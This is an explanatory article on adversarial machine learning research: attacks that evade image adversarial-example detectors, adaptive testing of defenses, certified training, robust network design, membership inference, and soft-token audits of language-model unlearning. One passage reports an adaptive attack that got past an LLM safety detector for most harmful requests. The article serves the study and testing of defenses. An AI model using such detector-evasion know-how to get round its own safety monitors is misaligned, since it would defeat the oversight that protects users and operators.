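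| Dataset | Confidence | Attacks that evaded the detector | Average largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 0.13 |

Another attack, which repeats the FGSM step several times, evaded the CIFAR-10 detector every time without changing any pixel by more than about 0.07. Sharma and Chen concluded that attacks could bypass feature squeezing with minimal visual distortion.

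That is convincing for CIFAR-10 but less so for MNIST, where the successful attacks changed some pixels by far more than 0.3. The MNIST results are compatible with Xu's claim that an attacker has to distort the digits heavily. But the results cast serious doubt on the detection rates against static attackers, because an attacker who had never heard of feature squeezing could have chosen a confidence of 40 instead of 10, and the detector would have missed most of the attacks.

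### Testing a defense properly

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen recent defenses and found that these tests had usually been too weak. They substantially reduced each defense's reported accuracy using only known techniques. They mainly advised designing a simple attack for each defense, aimed at the parts that matter, and checking that progress on the attack's objective brings the attack closer to success.

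One of the thirteen defenses was similar to feature squeezing, which wasn't itself among them. This defense adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the predictions change too much, again measured by L1 distance. A high-confidence adversarial example can pass this check, much as Sharma and Chen's examples evaded feature squeezing. The developers had therefore added a second check, which flags images that lie too far from the boundary between classes. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence example, then moved it gradually back toward the original image, and often found an image in between that passed both checks.

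According to Tramèr and colleagues, a common mistake is to reuse an attack built for an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Xu's adaptive test has this weakness, because it kept the settings of He's attack and changed little besides the threshold and the attacker's goals. Two techniques that became standard in 2018 would probably have made it stronger. One ignores the rounding step, but only when calculating the gradient. The other accounts for randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, whereas Xu's attacker had prepared for only three cutoffs.

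### Detectors in 2026

Feature squeezing still serves as a baseline. In October 2026, Kaul, Babar and colleagues tested a version with only median smoothing against thirteen static attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. Its accuracy at telling adversarial from clean images ranged from 50.0 percent, which is chance level, to 88.5 percent. Their own detector also uses rounding, but it rounds to prime numbers and uses secret random bits to choose the direction, so a pixel of 0.38 becomes either 0.37 or 0.41. Like Xu's random cutoff, it relies on keeping part of the defense unpredictable. It detected 84 to 90 percent of adaptive attacks, but the attacker didn't know the secret bits.

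Detectors without such a secret have done badly. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most about 0.03. Two of the detectors use the classifier's confidence, and two use activity inside the network. Between 98 and 100 percent of the successful adversarial examples got past them. The attacks worked within the pixel limit from the start, so the results avoid the problem with clipping.

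Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector uses a second network, which they trained on attacks designed to fool both networks together. With this training, 57 percent of the examples got through, with about 5 percent false positives. Without it, nearly all of them did. The improvement was specific to the L∞ limit, and about 96 percent of the examples still escaped under an L2 attack.

The same weakness appears in detectors that look for harmful requests or outputs in language models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tests its own detector against an adaptive attack on 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded for 98 percent of the requests on one model and 94 percent on another, and the detector flagged none of them.

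## The dissertation and the work at Intel Labs, 2019 to 2026

Xu's dissertation, which he defended in April 2019, combines the PDF attack and feature squeezing with a third project on provable robustness. He argued that researchers had come to neglect domain knowledge, meaning what people know about a task beyond the training data, because neural networks are so good at finding useful features on their own. In his abstract, which QData posted with the announcement of the defense, he describes the PDF attack as a use of domain knowledge to find weaknesses, since the search depended on knowing how PDFs are built and what malware has to do. Feature squeezing used the knowledge that pictures contain more detail than anyone needs to recognize them. The third project also used simple preprocessing, but to train models whose robustness he could prove.

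### Certified training with simpler inputs

The certificates for PDF classifiers covered changes to a file's tree. For an image, a certificate covers every picture within a stated distance of the original. Wong (2020), in another dissertation on adversarial defenses, calculated such certificates for neural networks and trained the networks to do well on them. For an image *x* with label *y*, certified training differs from adversarial training in which side of the true worst case it works on:

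$$L\big(f(x+\delta_{\text{attack}}),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\ \le\ \overline{L}(x,y,\varepsilon).$$

The left side is the error that a particular attack causes. A better attack might cause a larger error, so adversarial training can miss the worst perturbation. The right side is a calculated upper bound on the error from any perturbation. Certified training reduces this bound, and if the bound is low enough, no perturbation can change the label. But the bound may be far above the true worst case, in which case a robust model gets no certificate.

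Preprocessing can help by shrinking the perturbation before it reaches the model. For example, a model might take two pixels with brightness *a* and *b*, and label the picture "edge" if *a* − *b* − 0.2 is positive. For *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.15, the result is 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can lower *a* to 0.55 and raise *b* to 0.45, which makes the result −0.1 and changes the label. If the system first rounds each pixel to one bit, as in feature squeezing, *a* becomes 1 and *b* becomes 0 whatever the attacker does within that limit. The result is then always 0.8, so the label stays the same.

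But rounding enlarges a change that crosses the cutoff, so Xu had to analyze mathematically how preprocessing affects an adversary's strength. He combined this analysis with certified training and formal verification, and reported accurate models with the best verified robustness at the time.

*Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction* describes a related method that maps pixel values to intervals before the network processes them. All perturbed images that fall into the same intervals therefore get the same label. The number of interval combinations is finite, so a verifier can in principle check the relevant ones without examining the network's internals.

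A certificate is a much stronger result than a detection rate. Changing an attack's settings was enough to evade feature squeezing, but a valid certificate rules out every attack it covers, including those nobody has invented yet. The guarantee covers only the chosen distance measure and limit, however, and even a slight rotation can exceed a limit of 0.3 per pixel. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct.

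### Designing more robust image networks

In his best-documented work at Intel, Xu returned to adversarial training, which offers no certificate but is easier to apply to large networks. He co-wrote two studies of how a network's design affects its robustness after such training. ShengYun Peng of Georgia Tech is the first author and Xu the second on both papers, which have seven and nine authors.

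Larger networks tend to be more robust, so the many earlier studies of network design that let the number of parameters grow couldn't show which design changes had helped. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared components while holding the number of parameters at about 26 million, the size of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet and drew up 18 guidelines. Their later paper, *Robust Principles* (2023), set out three broader principles and tested them on more datasets and training methods.

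ResNet-50 slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a map of where a pattern appears, called a channel. An input stage shrinks the image, and four further stages of similar blocks process it. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is its number of channels. For a network with *n* stages after the input, Peng and colleagues summarized the balance between width *W* and depth *D* as

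$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

They left the last stage out of the ratio because earlier research had found that shrinking that stage improves robustness. ResNet-50 has widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6 in the other three stages, so its ratio is (21.3 + 32 + 42.7)/3 = 32. The most robust networks in a random sample had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Peng and colleagues chose a deeper and narrower network than ResNet-50, with widths of 36, 72 and 140 and depths of 5, 8 and 13, which give a ratio of about 9. If a network is much deeper and narrower than this, training becomes unstable, and the network may learn to resist only the simple attack it trains on.

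The input stage of ResNet-50 halves the image's height and width twice in quick succession. When the researchers moved the second halving to the next stage, accuracy under attack rose from 30.6 to 33.1 percent. The attack took ten gradient steps and changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its full range. Many newer networks instead cut the image into separate four-by-four-pixel squares. With that design, accuracy under attack was only 31.7 percent, but letting the squares overlap as much as possible raised it to 33.2 percent. Processing the image in smaller, overlapping steps therefore seems to help.

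Two changes within the blocks worked well. The first added squeeze-and-excitation units, which summarize each channel over the whole image and use the summaries to strengthen some channels and weaken others. The second replaced ReLU, the function the network applied after each filter, with SiLU, which is smooth where ReLU has a sharp corner. Smooth functions give more useful gradients during training. The table shows the effect of making the changes one after another.

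| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| + new depth and width | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| + new input stage | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| + SiLU | 62.0% | 39.7% |

The gains don't simply add up. Postponing the second halving added 2.5 points by itself, but the whole new input stage added only 1.0 once the depth and width had changed. In the *RobArch* experiments, combining the three best width settings gave a less robust network than some of them did alone. Some features that improve ordinary accuracy in other networks, such as using fewer activation functions per block, also did harm.

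An earlier study had found that squeeze-and-excitation reduces robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues suspected that the cause was the study's heavy compression of the channel summaries, by a factor of 16. In their own tests, robustness fell as compression increased, but networks with the unit were less robust than those without it only when the factor was above 32, so compression explains the disagreement only in part.

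For the final comparison, the researchers used a slower, stronger form of adversarial training and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of one black-box and three white-box attacks. The redesigned ResNet-50 labeled 44.1 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly under attack, compared with 35.0 percent for the original. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose, from 63.9 to 70.2 percent. The largest redesigned network reached 48.9 percent under attack, a record on the RobustBench leaderboard in January 2023.

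Both papers give the same ImageNet scores for the small, medium and large networks, so they appear to describe the same trained models. The new evidence in *Robust Principles* comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Peng and colleagues put the improvement there at 1 to 3 percentage points, but several gains were smaller. With a million extra computer-generated training images, the improvement fell from 3.5 points for a network with 37 million parameters to 1.3 points for one with 267 million. With 50 million generated images, the larger network gained only 0.4 points. Better design seems to help most when the network and training data are limited.

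AutoAttack is a fairer test of these networks than the static attacks were of feature squeezing, because the networks have no separate detector to evade. A stronger attack could still lower the scores. Even the record-setting network failed on about half of the pictures when no pixel changed by more than 0.016.

### Membership inference and testing tools

Xu has also worked on privacy. A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record, which could reveal that someone was once a patient at a certain hospital. *Membership-Doctor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared nine such attacks and six defenses on image classifiers. Xu was the third of five authors, who came from Intel and CISPA, a German research center for information security. Most of the attacks use a stand-in model to learn how a classifier's predictions differ between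 images it has trained on and new ones. The stand-in didn't need training data from the same source as the classifier's. Against one network, the attack was right 98.3 percent of the time with images collected from the internet and 98.2 percent with matching data. The difference in a model's uncertainty between training data and new data predicted the attacks' success better than overfitting, the common explanation, which the study measured as the difference in accuracy between the two. The best defense was to train on randomly altered copies of the images, which also made the classifier more accurate. It still gave some protection after the researchers adapted an attack to it.

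Intel has released two toolkits for testing robustness. Intel Labs' *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit*, or MART, lets researchers assemble tests for neural networks from reusable parts. The US defense research agency DARPA funded it, and Intel credits no individual authors. LLMart, which Intel open-sourced in January 2025, does a similar job for language models and the filters around them. In *LLMart*, Cornelius names Xu as one of the team's five members.

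### Auditing what a language model has forgotten

A company may discover private or copyrighted text in the training data of its language model and want to remove it. The surest way is to retrain the model without that text, but this is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that aim to remove specified information from a trained model. Few of these methods come with a guarantee, so someone has to check whether the information is gone.

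An auditor can use soft tokens to check whether a language model has forgotten a passage. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft token is a vector that the auditor adds directly to the prompt. It needn't correspond to any real word. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can adjust the vector until the model produces the passage it was supposed to forget. Researchers had previously extracted supposedly unlearned text this way and taken their success as evidence that the unlearning had failed.

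Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this conclusion follows. Haokun Chen, who is not the Chen of the PDF study, did the work during an internship at Intel Labs. Xu is the third of four authors, and the paper appears to be his most recent on security. For a prompt *p* and a passage *c*, the auditor looks for the soft tokens *s* that maximize

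$$P(c \mid p, s).$$

The auditor must already know *c*, because the search uses it as the target. The passage the model produces may therefore be stored in the soft tokens and not in the model.

Chen and colleagues measured how many soft tokens they needed to make a model complete each prompt correctly. They started with a small number and doubled it whenever the search failed, up to 16. If unlearning works and the audit is sound, an unlearned model should need more soft tokens than one that still holds the information.

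They first tried *Who Is Harry Potter?*, a version of the language model Llama 2 that its developers had altered to forget the Harry Potter books. It needed between 4.1 and 6.5 soft tokens on average, depending on the format of the prompt. Llama 3, which had no such alteration, needed 5.6. This comparison is weak because the two models differ in other ways, and Llama 3 had probably been trained on a great deal of text about Harry Potter. The unlearned model was also a poor example of forgetting, because in a chat format it revealed all the supposedly unlearned information when the researchers reworded the questions.

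The second benchmark, TOFU, gives a cleaner test because its questions and answers are about writers who don't exist, so a model released before TOFU can't have learned about them. Researchers first train a model on these invented facts and then try to remove some of them. Chen and colleagues compared the original models, the models trained on the invented facts, and models altered by seven unlearning methods.

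| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range of seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

The original Llama 2 had not been trained on data about the invented writers, yet it produced the answers about as easily as the model that had. With a longer search, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. The Llama 3 figures are slightly less conclusive because Llama 3 came out after TOFU, so its training data may have included the benchmark.

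None of the differences between models was statistically significant. The number of soft tokens varied so much from prompt to prompt that it could have hidden a small difference. But an audit has to distinguish a model that contains the facts from one that doesn't, and this audit showed no sign of doing so.

To test the models on text they had not seen, the researchers then generated strings of random letters, digits and symbols, which are almost certain not to appear in any training data, and searched for soft tokens that would make a model write them. A single soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Some searches failed and had to start again, but none more than ten times. The researchers stopped at that length because of the computation required, so the limit may be higher.

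This is possible because a soft token has ample room for the whole string, and the model only has to translate the vector into text. Each character came from a set of 94, so a random string of 150 characters holds 150 × log₂ 94, or roughly 980 bits of information. A soft token for these models consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is more than 65,000 bits.

### Why an audit needs a control

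The value of an audit result depends on how much more likely it is when the model holds the information than when it doesn't:

$$\frac{P(\text{passage appears}\mid\text{model holds it})}{P(\text{passage appears}\mid\text{model doesn't hold it})}.$$

For soft tokens both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is also about 1 and the result isn't evidence either way. An auditor who tests only the unlearned model sees the passage appear but can't know that the ratio is about 1. To measure the audit's false positive rate, the auditor also has to run the same test on a model that wasn't trained on the passage, or on comparable material that the unlearned model wasn't trained on. A company with no copy of its model from before training on the text could write new passages of similar length and style and test those.

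The study doesn't show that the seven unlearning methods worked. A test that extracts everything can't distinguish a model that holds a passage from one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues warned against using soft tokens to declare unlearning methods ineffective, but noted that simple rewording had already defeated many of these methods. Rewording is better evidence when the new question doesn't contain the answer, because the answer must then come from the model or from a lucky guess.

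The same reasoning applies to other audits. When some researchers trained an unlearned model further on unrelated text, forgotten information came back. The unrelated text can't have supplied that information, so this is fairly strong evidence that the model still held it. Retraining on part of the forgotten material is harder to interpret, because that part may reveal some of the rest. An auditor can also search for prompts made of ordinary tokens, which carry far less information than soft ones. Chen and colleagues thought this might be more suitable for audits but didn't test it. They also didn't test whether soft tokens fitted to some passages can make the model produce others, which would be harder to explain by information the auditor had put into the tokens.

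They also looked for traces in the soft tokens themselves by training a classifier to tell whether a soft token came from a model trained on TOFU. The classifier separated its training examples, but its results for the unlearned models were inconclusive.

The experiments used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, although the researchers expected larger ones to behave the same way. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues called soft tokens inappropriate for verifying unlearning. In the published abstract, they wrote that the attacks "can be an inadequate tool" in a "strong auditor setting" and must be used carefully. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the tests assume an auditor who has full access to the model and knows the exact passage.

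Chen and colleagues also raised the possibility that no test of a finished model can show whether a record has been removed. Training with and without a record can produce the same model, so an auditor would have no difference to find. A company would then have to prove that it had carried out an approved removal procedure, whatever its effect on the model.
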